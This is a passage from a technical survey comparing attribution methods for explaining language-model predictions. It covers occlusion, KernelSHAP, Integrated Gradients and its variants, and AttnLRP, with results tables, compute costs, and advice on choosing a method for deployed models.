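Much of the recent work on larger models compares gradient-based methods with attention or new techniques and leaves out perturbation-based attribution. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual sentences to complete, questions about a passage, and film reviews. They set the embeddings of the highest-scored tokens to zero and recorded the probability of the correct next token, then did the reverse, keeping only those tokens. The table gives the difference between the two results, summed over different numbers of tokens, and higher values are better.

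| Method | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The paper's own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, takes the direction in the model's final layer that represents the correct token and traces it back to the input through a simplified, linear version of the network.

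Integrated Gradients outperforms the plain gradient on all three tasks, the opposite of the result from the rewriting test. One reason may be that Integrated Gradients usually uses a zero embedding as its baseline, so setting an embedding to zero measures nearly the same effect that the method estimates.

The film reviews were hard for every method except the new one. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that this is because sentiment is spread over many words, while the answer to a question is usually in one place. Integrated Gradients did poorly on reviews but well on questions with the same model, so a ranking of methods on one kind of task may not hold for another.

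Rankings can also change on a single dataset, depending on the measure. *DMDIntel* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts labelled for hate speech. Masking the words the method ranked highest caused large drops in accuracy, but the method missed many relevant words because it concentrated on a few explicit slurs and overlooked less obvious context. That might satisfy a moderator who wanted to know what triggered the classifier, but not one who wanted all of the evidence.

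A few studies test both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods on current models, but on little data. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares two gradient-based methods with LIME, occlusion and ReAgent on six models of up to about two billion parameters, using four tests of faithfulness. It uses only seven prompts, too few to rank the two families.

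Their own method is a more careful form of occlusion. For a response r to a prompt p, the score of token i is

Aᵢ = log( P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) )

To calculate the second probability, Shilpika and colleagues try every token in the vocabulary in position i and weight each result by how likely the model finds that token, given the rest of the prompt. Absurd replacements count for almost nothing, so the score depends much less on strange texts than it does in ordinary occlusion. Trying the entire vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation, so they suggest making the method more practical by trying only the most likely tokens.

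### When methods disagree

If two methods estimate the same quantity and disagree, at least one of them is wrong. This applies to KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, provided they use the same substitute for missing words. Most pairs of methods estimate different quantities, so they can disagree about a model and both be correct. Occlusion and Shapley values did so in the earlier example with two words of praise, either of which was enough on its own.

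Attribution methods can also be biased regardless of what the model does. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested for such biases using texts that contain nothing to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They then fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same kind, with ten random seeds each, and recorded the position of the top-scored token in 1,000 test sequences. Since no position was informative, an unbiased method should on average have picked every position equally often.

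They measured bias as the Jensen-Shannon distance between the actual distribution and an even one, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On BERT, the plain gradient had distances of 0.39 to 0.53 across three such datasets. Integrated Gradients had 0.11 to 0.23, and the two perturbation-based methods, LIME and a SHAP variant called Partition SHAP, had 0.15 to 0.26. On ModernBERT, the gradient strongly favoured the start of the text in one dataset but was nearly even in another, with a distance of only 0.05. On that second dataset, however, it strongly favoured particular punctuation marks, with a distance of 0.56.

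It is hard to say how much of this bias comes from the method rather than the model. The output of a model trained on random labels may really depend more on the first token than on the tenth. But all of the methods were applied to the same models, so the large differences between the methods can't come from the models alone.

Kamp and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real task, recognising whether a text describes a cause and its effect. They joined three sentences of the same class in all six possible orders, so that the strongest evidence should appear equally often in each position. The models scored above 0.98. For ModernBERT's explanations of causal texts, Partition SHAP had the largest position bias (0.11) and LIME almost none (0.01), although both are perturbation-based. For BERT's explanations of the same texts, Integrated Gradients was the most biased.

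In most of these comparisons, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased. On the artificial data, this held in all six combinations of dataset and model for position bias and in four of six for vocabulary bias. Kamp and colleagues cautiously conclude that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable.

This conclusion depends on the other methods being mostly right. If five methods stay close to an even distribution and one doesn't, that one will be both the most unusual and the most biased. If the five shared a bias, the unbiased method would look unusual. Something like this may have happened with Bastings and colleagues' single planted tokens. The L2 norm of the gradient nearly always found them, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline mostly missed them, so a majority vote among the three could have gone against the only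 one that was right.

The usual deletion scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, also can't resolve disagreements between methods when the model has learned little. On random sequences of punctuation marks, both scores were close to zero for all six methods, so they did not reveal the gradient's strong biases. The amount of disagreement also seems to vary with the task. Kamp and colleagues point to a 2020 comparison of methods on text classifiers and a 2022 benchmark on misogyny detection, whose conflicting findings suggest that the choice of task is partly responsible.

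## What makes gradient-based explanations more reliable?

Gradient-based methods depend heavily on their settings, which are also the easiest thing to change. Other remedies use a different path to the baseline, alter the backward pass or train the model differently. Except for the step counts in Bartička's epoch experiment, the studies below tested their remedies on finished models. So they can show that a remedy improves an explanation, but not that it keeps explanations from getting worse during overfitting.

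### Baseline, noise and steps

Bartička tried four baseline inputs for Integrated Gradients, using 50 steps and three trained models of each size. One baseline was a constructed input to which the model gave a probability of about 0.5. The table shows top-1 overlap with human word ratings.

| Baseline input | BERT-base | BERT-medium | BERT-small | BERT-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.293 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.416 |
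| Padding tokens | 0.255 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.407 |
| Average embedding | 0.186 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.365 |
| Input with a probability near 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.292 |
| Random scores | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.065 |

On BERT-base, using zeros instead of the average embedding gained 0.107, slightly more than Integrated Gradients lost between one epoch and five. The constructed input did worst on all four models, perhaps because an input can produce a neutral output without containing neutral words. If praise and criticism cancel out in the baseline, an ordinary word in a negative review can get a high score just for replacing a word of praise. On the Czech news articles, the choice of baseline mattered less, and padding tokens did slightly better than zeros on two of the three models.

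*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) compared padding with the mask token, a baseline Bartička did not try, on three models, each fine-tuned on three sets of film reviews. The mask token raised the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients in all nine cases. For BERT, it rose from 0.235 to 0.345 on short reviews and from 0.117 to 0.302 on IMDb. Gradient × input, which has no baseline, scored nearly the same in both sets of results, so the test itself had barely changed.

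Enguehard argues that the padding embedding is untrained and may lie close to some words and far from others. Pretraining, in contrast, taught the model to treat the mask token as a stand-in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) add in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* that the mask token is closer to neutral. For inputs of 25, 50 and 100 tokens, the model's output was below 0.1 on mask tokens but at least 0.69 on padding.

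These comparisons do not show whether the mask token is also a better baseline than zeros. Enguehard describes the padding embedding as all zeros, but padding and zeros gave different scores in Bartička's BERT-base models, so the padding embedding can't have been all zeros there. In Bastings and colleagues' tests, the mask baseline found a single planted token far more often than zeros did, but the two did equally well when the token mattered only in context. Many generative models have no mask token to use as a baseline.

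SmoothGrad × input is even more sensitive to its noise level, as Bartička's results with 50 noisy copies show:

| Noise level | BERT-base | BERT-medium | BERT-small | BERT-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.343 | 0.410 | 0.424 | 0.406 |
| 15% | 0.116 | 0.324 | 0.354 | 0.425 |
| 25% | 0.091 | 0.277 | 0.299 | 0.385 |

The size of the embeddings may explain why noise hurts BERT-base most. If each of n numbers gets noise with standard deviation σ, the embedding moves by about σ√n. BERT-base has 768 numbers per token and BERT-mini has 256, so the same noise moves a BERT-base embedding about 1.7 times as far. The models also differ in depth, so this is at most part of the reason. The lowest noise level tested was 5%, and a lower one might suit BERT-base better.

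Baselines and noise levels are hard to tune because a developer seldom knows which words should score high. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) omits Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad from its comparison partly for this reason. Planted tokens would give a developer known answers to tune against.

The number of integration steps is easier to choose because completeness can be checked without labels. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured how far the sum of the scores was from its theoretical value at different step counts. The number of steps needed to keep this error small varied between inputs, so they recommend setting it separately for each input.

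A simple procedure starts with 20 intervals and doubles the number until the completeness gap is below 5%. With the trapezoid rule, each doubling can reuse all the earlier gradients. If the model's outputs on the input and the baseline are almost equal, a percentage is meaningless and a fixed tolerance works better. Errors in different words' attributions can cancel in the sum, so it also helps to check that the ranking of words has stopped changing.

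More accurate integration does not necessarily make an explanation much better. For BERT on short reviews, Enguehard found that increasing the number of integration steps from 50 to 250 cut the average gap from 0.304 to 0.055 but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352.

### Other paths to the baseline

Integrated Gradients moves all the words from the baseline to their real embeddings at once, in a straight line. Discretized Integrated Gradients, proposed by Sanyal and Ren, follows a bent path that stays closer to real words. It starts at the word being explained and works towards the baseline. At each step, it picks an anchor from the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, then adjusts the anchor so that no coordinate moves away from the baseline. Coordinates that already lie between the current word's value and the baseline's stay the same. Each of the others is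 set to the current word's value, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline, where m is the number of steps.

For example, suppose the word's embedding is (4, 4), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (3, 5) and m = 4. The 3 stays because it lies between 0 and 4, but the 5 falls outside that range, so the method replaces it with 4 − 4/4 = 3. The next point on the path is therefore (3, 3), and the anchor becomes the current word for the next step. Of the two search rules, Greedy picks the neighbour that the correction moves least, and MaxCount picks the one with the most numbers that need no correction. The method multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point and adds up the products.

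Enguehard has a different objection to the straight path. When all the words move together, a sentence halfway along may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore moves one word at a time. Its baseline for word i, written x̄ⁱ, is the real sentence with only that word replaced by the mask token:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⁱᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

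where j runs over the numbers in the word's embedding. The method then divides all the scores by one common norm.

Enguehard notes that completeness holds here for each word separately, so scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x̄ⁱ). This is the occlusion score obtained by replacing word i with a mask token. Dividing all the scores by the same norm does not change their order, so with exact integration the method ranks words the same way occlusion does. For a 25-word sentence and 50 steps, it needs 1,250 forward and backward passes, while occlusion needs 26 forward passes and has no integration error. Enguehard took about five days on one graphics card to explain BERT's predictions for 2,000 IMDb reviews.

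Enguehard's comparison does not include occlusion. The table shows comprehensiveness on short film reviews with each of the two baselines. The last row comes from Sinha Roy and Kundu, and the other rows come from Enguehard.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
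| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Uniform Discretized | – | 0.389 | – | 0.293 |

The sequential method is effectively perturbation-based, and it did best on a test that also removes words. Like occlusion, it has the weakness of giving two words of praise a score of zero each when either alone would be enough for the model's prediction.

The table also helps explain why Sanyal and Ren reported that their discretized path usually beat the straight one, while it lost in Enguehard's main results. Each result holds for the baseline used in that paper. Across Enguehard's nine combinations of model and dataset, the discretized path always had higher comprehensiveness with padding, and the straight path always did with the mask token. On BERT, the order changed because the straight path improved with the mask token, while the discretized path scored about the same with either baseline.

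Sinha Roy and Kundu point out that nothing spreads the discretized path's points evenly between the word and the baseline, which may explain why it benefited so little. If most of the points lie near the word, the baseline affects only the last stretch, where a single gradient approximates a long jump. The integration errors they measured fit this explanation. For BERT, the discretized scores missed the correct sum by a median of 44% on short reviews and 110% on IMDb. Numerical errors this large may account for the method's poor results, which Enguehard takes as evidence that realistic points matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

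Sinha Roy and Kundu's own method, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, addresses the uneven spacing by placing evenly spaced points on the straight line. It then picks an anchor word near each point using the Greedy or MaxCount rule and corrects the anchors as before. For BERT, this lowered the median error to between 15% and 26% on the three review datasets, still well above the usual 5% limit.

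Their comparison changes both the path and the baseline. The new method uses the mask token, but the scores they give for ordinary Integrated Gradients on short reviews are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Enguehard's straight path with the mask token scored higher than the new method on both models in the table. These scores come from separate papers, but the papers report closely matching results for Integrated Gradients with padding, so the comparison is reasonable. For these classifiers, changing the baseline token seems to help more than replacing the straight path.

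### Changing the backward pass

Another approach keeps the input as it is and changes how the backward pass divides the output among the words. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) started from gradient × input and checked whether the scores entering each part of a transformer add up to the same total as those leaving it. They found that the totals differ in two parts, layer normalisation and attention.

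Layer normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread. If every number in the list doubles, the output stays practically the same, so the gradient × input scores before this step must add up to almost zero. With a variance Var and a small constant ε that prevents division by zero,

sum before = ε / (ε + Var) · sum after

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the sum remains. The individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

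As a simplified example, a model might divide the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8), then add the two numbers to output 1.4. Gradient × input gives the 3 a score of 0.096 and the 4 a score of −0.096, even though the 4 contributes more to the output. The derivative is correct, because raising the 4 slightly lowers the output, but it is a poor measure of how much each number contributed. If the backward pass treats the length as a constant 5, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8.

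Attention has a similar problem. Each output is a weighted sum of token representations, but the weights also depend on the tokens, which changes the sum of the attribution scores. Ali and colleagues treat both the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants in the backward pass, then run ordinary gradient × input. This needs only small code changes and no extra passes.

To test it, they started from texts made up entirely of "unknown word" tokens and restored the real words in order of score, starting with the highest. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better.

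| Method | Short film reviews | IMDb | Emotion in tweets | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| Constant normalisation factor | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.838 |
| Random scores | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.640 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalisation rule. The drawback of the attention rule is that it gives a word no credit for affecting the output by directing attention elsewhere.

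Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, restore that credit. Where the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each of the two gets half the relevance. If a weight of 0.8 times a value of 5 has a relevance of 4, Ali and colleagues' rule gives all 4 to the value, while AttnLRP gives 2 to each. The split follows from Shapley values with a baseline of zero, since neither factor produces anything alone. AttnLRP then passes the weight's share back through the softmax that produced the weights:

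Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ the corresponding output, and R′ the relevance that arrives at the outputs. For layer normalisation, AttnLRP keeps the rule of Ali and colleagues.

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two output curves. For Llama 2 on IMDb, AttnLRP scored 2.50, compared with 1.72 for Ali and colleagues' rules, 1.23 for Integrated Gradients and 0.12 for gradient × input. KernelSHAP required too much computation to run on the language models, but on a vision transformer it scored 4.71, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP.

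Arras and colleagues compared the methods on a grammatical task. Six pretrained models chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the researchers used each attribution method to explain the difference between the two forms' scores. For four of the models, the table shows how often at least one of the two tokens with the highest attribution scores belonged to the verb's subject.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
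|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Constant attention and normalisation | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

On Llama, AttnLRP performs far better than the gradient norm, which is barely better than chance. On BERT-base, the gradient norm performs as well as AttnLRP and needs no special rules. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differs so much between model families. They also computed AttnLRP as gradient × input on a slightly modified network. This approach was almost twice as fast on BERT-base as the original software.

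Later work tries to fill gaps in these rules. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions ignore the part of the network that encodes word positions, and so lose some relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to make relevance propagation work on any architecture. Its method sends relevance backward through the graph of operations that automatic-differentiation software already records.

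It is unknown whether any of these rules would remain reliable under overfitting. Chefer and colleagues' method also propagates relevance, and its overlap with human ratings fell as Bartička's models overfitted. AttnLRP uses the derivative of the attention softmax, which Ali and colleagues' rules leave out. If overfitting makes attention change more sharply, those simpler rules might be more reliable, even though AttnLRP did better on most of the finished models.

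### Training the model for better gradients

Better settings and rules can't smooth out a model whose gradients really do fluctuate. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, change the model instead. For each training text x, they compute the gradient, find the k words with the lowest values, and replace each with the preceding high-gradient word. This gives a second text, x̃, of the same length. They then minimise

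loss = classification loss + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

The KL divergence is zero when the model gives both texts the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. Training the model to keep it low teaches the model to ignore words with low gradients. Setting λ = 1 worked in all the experiments. The extra text doubles the memory needed for each batch. On a standard set of small images, training took about 155 minutes instead of 47.

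The language experiments used an LSTM. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.265 to 0.306, and its sufficiency improved from 0.054 to 0.002. The gains were much smaller on the other two tasks. In one of them, judging whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency improved from 0.461 to 0.419, but random scores did better, at 0.366.

Some of the improvement in sufficiency is expected, because training rewards the model for giving the same answer when low-gradient words are removed, and sufficiency measures nearly the same thing. Comprehensiveness is also hard to compare between models because its attainable range depends on the model. Random scores for both versions would have shown how much of the gain came from the model, but the results include only one set.

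Saliency-guided training mostly did not help the only transformers in the study, which classified artificial time series. For Integrated Gradients, their precision relative to random scores fell from 0.061 to 0.044, and recall fell from 0.182 to 0.176. A convolutional network improved on both measures. So there is little reason yet to expect saliency-guided training to help a fine-tuned BERT. There is better support for Li and colleagues' method, which penalizes large gradients and unstable outputs during fine-tuning, because it improved Integrated Gradients on a transformer that classified film reviews.

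Hase and colleagues added shortened texts to the training data to make deletion tests fairer. This could also improve the attribution scores, because a mask baseline would then resemble inputs from both pretraining and fine-tuning. But the points between the baseline and the real text still wouldn't correspond to any sentence, so gradients there could remain erratic.

### Simpler ways to limit overfitting

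If overfitting damages gradient-based explanations, standard remedies for overfitting, such as early stopping, weight decay or averaging over checkpoints, might make the explanations more reliable. None of the studies discussed here compares explanations with and without these remedies.

Bartička's epoch experiment indirectly supports early stopping, since Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad × input both did best after one epoch. But accuracy may peak at a different epoch, so a developer might have to choose between better explanations and higher accuracy. Held-out loss is a better signal for stopping than explanation drift, because drift can be low when explanations are consistently poor.

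Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every training step, might make the output less steep, but it might not reduce curvature enough to matter. Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints produces a new model, whose gradients might be smoother. Averaging the checkpoints' attributions instead would cancel some of their random errors, but the result would not describe any single model, and the deployed model may rely on different words from the others. The planted-token experiment proposed earlier could test all of these remedies, because it would show whether the scores improved while the model's reliance on the token stayed the same.

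## Which method should one choose for a deployed language model?

The choice depends mainly on whether one has the model's weights and how long the texts are. For a classifier that reads short texts, occlusion is a good starting point, and KernelSHAP is worth the extra computation where any one of several words might be enough to produce the classifier's output. For long texts, AttnLRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, and it did well in most comparisons on finished models. Without the weights, only perturbation-based methods are possible. Gradient-based scores should be treated with more caution after long fine-tuning, though the evidence comes mainly from BERT-base on film reviews.

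### Access to the model

Someone who hosts a model can compute its gradients, but a customer who uses it through an API normally cannot. If the API returns each token's log-probability, the customer can still use occlusion as they would on a local model.

If the interface returns only text, the user first has to turn that text into a number. *llmSHAP* (2025) does this by comparing the answer to a shortened prompt with the answer to the full one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) describes another framework that needs only queries.

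Testing altered prompts takes many queries when the model samples its answers at random. If the model answers yes or no, twenty answers to the same prompt estimate a probability of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.11, which is too coarse to detect the effect of most single words. Even collecting twenty answers each for a 292-token prompt and the 292 versions with one token changed takes 5,860 queries.

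Scoring larger units reduces the number of prompts needed. The tests in *llmSHAP* treat each symptom in a patient description as one unit. Exact Shapley values need 1,024 different prompts for ten symptoms but only 16 for four. Larger units also allow more natural replacements. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" would produce a city that does not exist. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, can treat the city and state as one unit and swap "Palm Coast, FL" for "Seattle, WA".

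For a long text, one can also occlude each sentence first, and then each token of the highest-scoring sentence. For a 292-token article with twelve sentences of about 24 tokens, this takes 37 passes instead of 293. The shortcut fails when several sentences repeat the same evidence, because occluding one of them changes the model's output little.

### What an explanation costs

The table shows the computation required for the average text lengths in Bartička's two datasets. "Work" is the number of tokens the model processes over all passes. It counts a backward pass the same as a forward pass, which is about right if the software does not compute derivatives for the weights. If it does, as in training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

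| Method | Passes, 24 tokens | Passes, 292 tokens | Work, 24 tokens | Work, 292 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 48 | 584 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 forward, 50 backward | 2,400 | 29,200 |
| Occlusion | 25 forward | 293 forward | 600 | 85,556 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 masks | 500 forward | 500 forward | 12,000 | 146,000 |
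| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 2,000 forward | 2,000 forward | 48,000 | 584,000 |

Occlusion takes a quarter as much compute as Integrated Gradients on the short text and three times as much on the long one. The two methods take the same amount of compute at 99 tokens.

The KernelSHAP rows understate how much its compute grows with text length, because longer texts need more masks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the number of forward passes as the number of samples times the number of tokens, which fits a fixed number of masks per token. On that basis, the long text needs twelve times as many passes, each about twelve times as long, so it takes almost 150 times the compute.

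In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a fine-tuned BERT-base model's predictions on 500 restaurant reviews, using five random seeds and one A100 graphics card.

| Method | Rank correlation between seeds | Shared words among the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
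| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |
| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 |

Even with 2,000 masks, two KernelSHAP explanations of the same prediction by the same model shared only about half of their top five words. The correlations exaggerate the disagreement because they also count the order of unimportant words, but a user would see the top five. KernelSHAP can therefore be unreliable for a single review even when its average score is steady from epoch to epoch.

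Yang and colleagues train a second BERT model to predict the Shapley values instead of computing them for each text. This model takes less than 50 milliseconds per review and always gives the same answer for the same text. But training it requires about 5,000 reference explanations, which at 184 seconds each would take more than ten days to compute on one GPU. Every newly fine-tuned model needs a new set, so the method is worthwhile only for a model that stays in service for a long time and needs many explanations.

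Gradient-based methods need more memory than methods that use only forward passes. In a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them all. For BERT-base, with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, the attention weights alone for a 292-token text come to 12 × 12 × 292², or 12.3 million numbers, which take up 49 megabytes at four bytes each. Running all 50 steps of Integrated Gradients at once would require about 2.5 gigabytes for these weights, while batches of five would require a tenth as much. For a 24-token text, the weights take up a third of a megabyte per step.

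On larger models, the trade-off is between memory and time. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanation methods as Llama-3.1-8B summarised 70 news articles. AttnLRP raised peak memory from 16.1 to 24.1 gigabytes and cut the speed from 7.5 to 3.5 tokens per second. AtMan, a perturbation-based method that suppresses attention to one token at a time, used almost no extra memory but cut the speed to 1.7 tokens per second. That figure overstates AtMan's speed because it excludes the articles on which AtMan failed or took too long.

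Huang and Chan ran Integrated Gradients on the same model with only 16 steps, as a compromise between stable scores and memory use. Using 50 steps would take about three times as much computation.

### Choosing what to explain in generated text

A classifier has an obvious output to explain, but a text generator produces a new probability distribution at every token. One option is to explain a single token, such as the "yes" at the start of an answer. Another is to explain a whole answer y to a prompt x through its log-probability:

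log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Captum uses this sum when the user specifies an answer. The sum is useful for questions about the answer as a whole, but it can hide opposite effects on different words. Miglani and colleagues explain the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" to a prompt that introduces Dave as a lawyer from Palm Coast, FL, and ends with "His personal interests include". The first three columns show their Shapley values for each interest, and the last column gives their total.

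| Part of the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

The city seems irrelevant to the answer as a whole, although it had the largest effect on both "golf" and "hiking". Miglani and colleagues describe the scores as effects on probability, but a score above 1 only makes sense for log-probability. On that scale, a score of 1.08 means "golf" became about 2.9 times as likely.

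The amount of computation each method needs changes when every token of a long answer gets its own attribution scores. Each time occlusion removes a prompt token, one forward pass over the altered prompt and the original answer gives new log-probabilities for all the answer's tokens. A gradient-based method needs at least one backward pass for each answer token. For a 292-token prompt and a 100-token answer, occlusion takes 293 forward passes, the plain gradient takes 100 backward passes, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 5,000 backward passes.

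The remaining option is the kind of contrast that Tan and colleagues used to compare checkpoints. For two tokens, a and b, it is

Δℓ = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b)

where ℓ is a token's logit. This equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, since the softmax divides both probabilities by the same number. In their example of the forbidden comma, suppose that one word in the prompt raises the logits of the comma and of "and" by 3 each. An explanation of the comma alone would give that word a score of 3, though it did nothing to make the model prefer the comma. In the contrast, its score is 0.

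A contrast requires someone to choose the alternative token. When Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives for each of twelve failures, on average 7.5 of the ten words that contributed most to the mistake stayed the same. The choice therefore affects the explanation, but a reasonable substitute would not give an unrelated one.

### Contrastive attribution on real failures

Tan and colleagues also tested how often such contrasts help explain mistakes on standard benchmarks. They collected failures from two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They used four larger language models to suggest the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the suggestions. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would correct the answer, and kept only cases in which the model had assigned the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

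| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable for attribution | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Only about a fifth of the failures passed. The most common obstacle was finding an alternative token, which the researchers could not do for about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. Many mistakes have no single token where a different choice would have made the answer correct.

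Two people read heatmaps of the AttnLRP scores for the usable cases and judged whether each heatmap revealed the reason for the mistake. Most did on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, many mistakes remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. In a detailed analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heatmap was enough to explain the mistake in 34 (60%).

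It is less clear what share of all failures this represents. The three benchmarks had 626 failures, and the percentages in the table imply about 145 usable cases, more than the 57 in the detailed analysis. The heatmaps explained about 14% of all failures if 60% of the 145 were readable, but about 5% if the 34 cases were the only readable ones.

Judging whether a heatmap explains a mistake is also subjective. Before the two readers discussed their criteria, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases but only about half of the MATH and EvalPlus cases. Discussion raised agreement on EvalPlus to 88%. Both readers knew which token was wrong and which would have been right, which makes it easier to read an explanation into the scores. Tan and colleagues report no test with random heatmaps, which would have shown how often readers find an explanation where there is none.

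Tan and colleagues ran a more objective test on 60 failures, masking the highest-scored words until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 words with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the simpler rules of Ali and colleagues, and 3.7 with the plain gradient. The first two methods succeeded every time, and the gradient succeeded in 96.7% of cases. However, the model did not have to prefer the right token afterwards, so some successes may only show that damaging the prompt changed the output.

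The most common pattern in the heatmaps was too little weight on a relevant word, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any. Deleting words cannot fix that, but stating the instruction more prominently might. Contrastive attribution is therefore useful to a developer who has the model's weights and can identify one wrong token, but it would leave most failures unexplained if used routinely.

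When a model reasons at length before answering, its final answer may depend more on its own text than on the prompt, which complicates attribution. Tan and colleagues switched this reasoning off for three of the four benchmarks. When they switched it on for 21 IFEval cases, their interpretation stayed the same in 16.

### Debugging, audit and the end user

A fast method is good enough for debugging if the developer tests each lead by editing the text, because a wrong lead then does little harm. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) recommends Integrated Gradients for this purpose. The study compares it with KernelSHAP and attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers) on a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on film-review sentences. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" and gave stable scores, while KernelSHAP's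 scores varied between runs.

This is weak evidence for choosing Integrated Gradients over KernelSHAP. Kancharla judged the explanations by eye and measured neither their quality nor their running time. Kancharla also judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction, which is closer to a test of plausibility. Integrated Gradients uses no random sampling, so it gives the same scores for the same text every time, even if they are wrong. KernelSHAP's scores may have varied only because it used too few masks.

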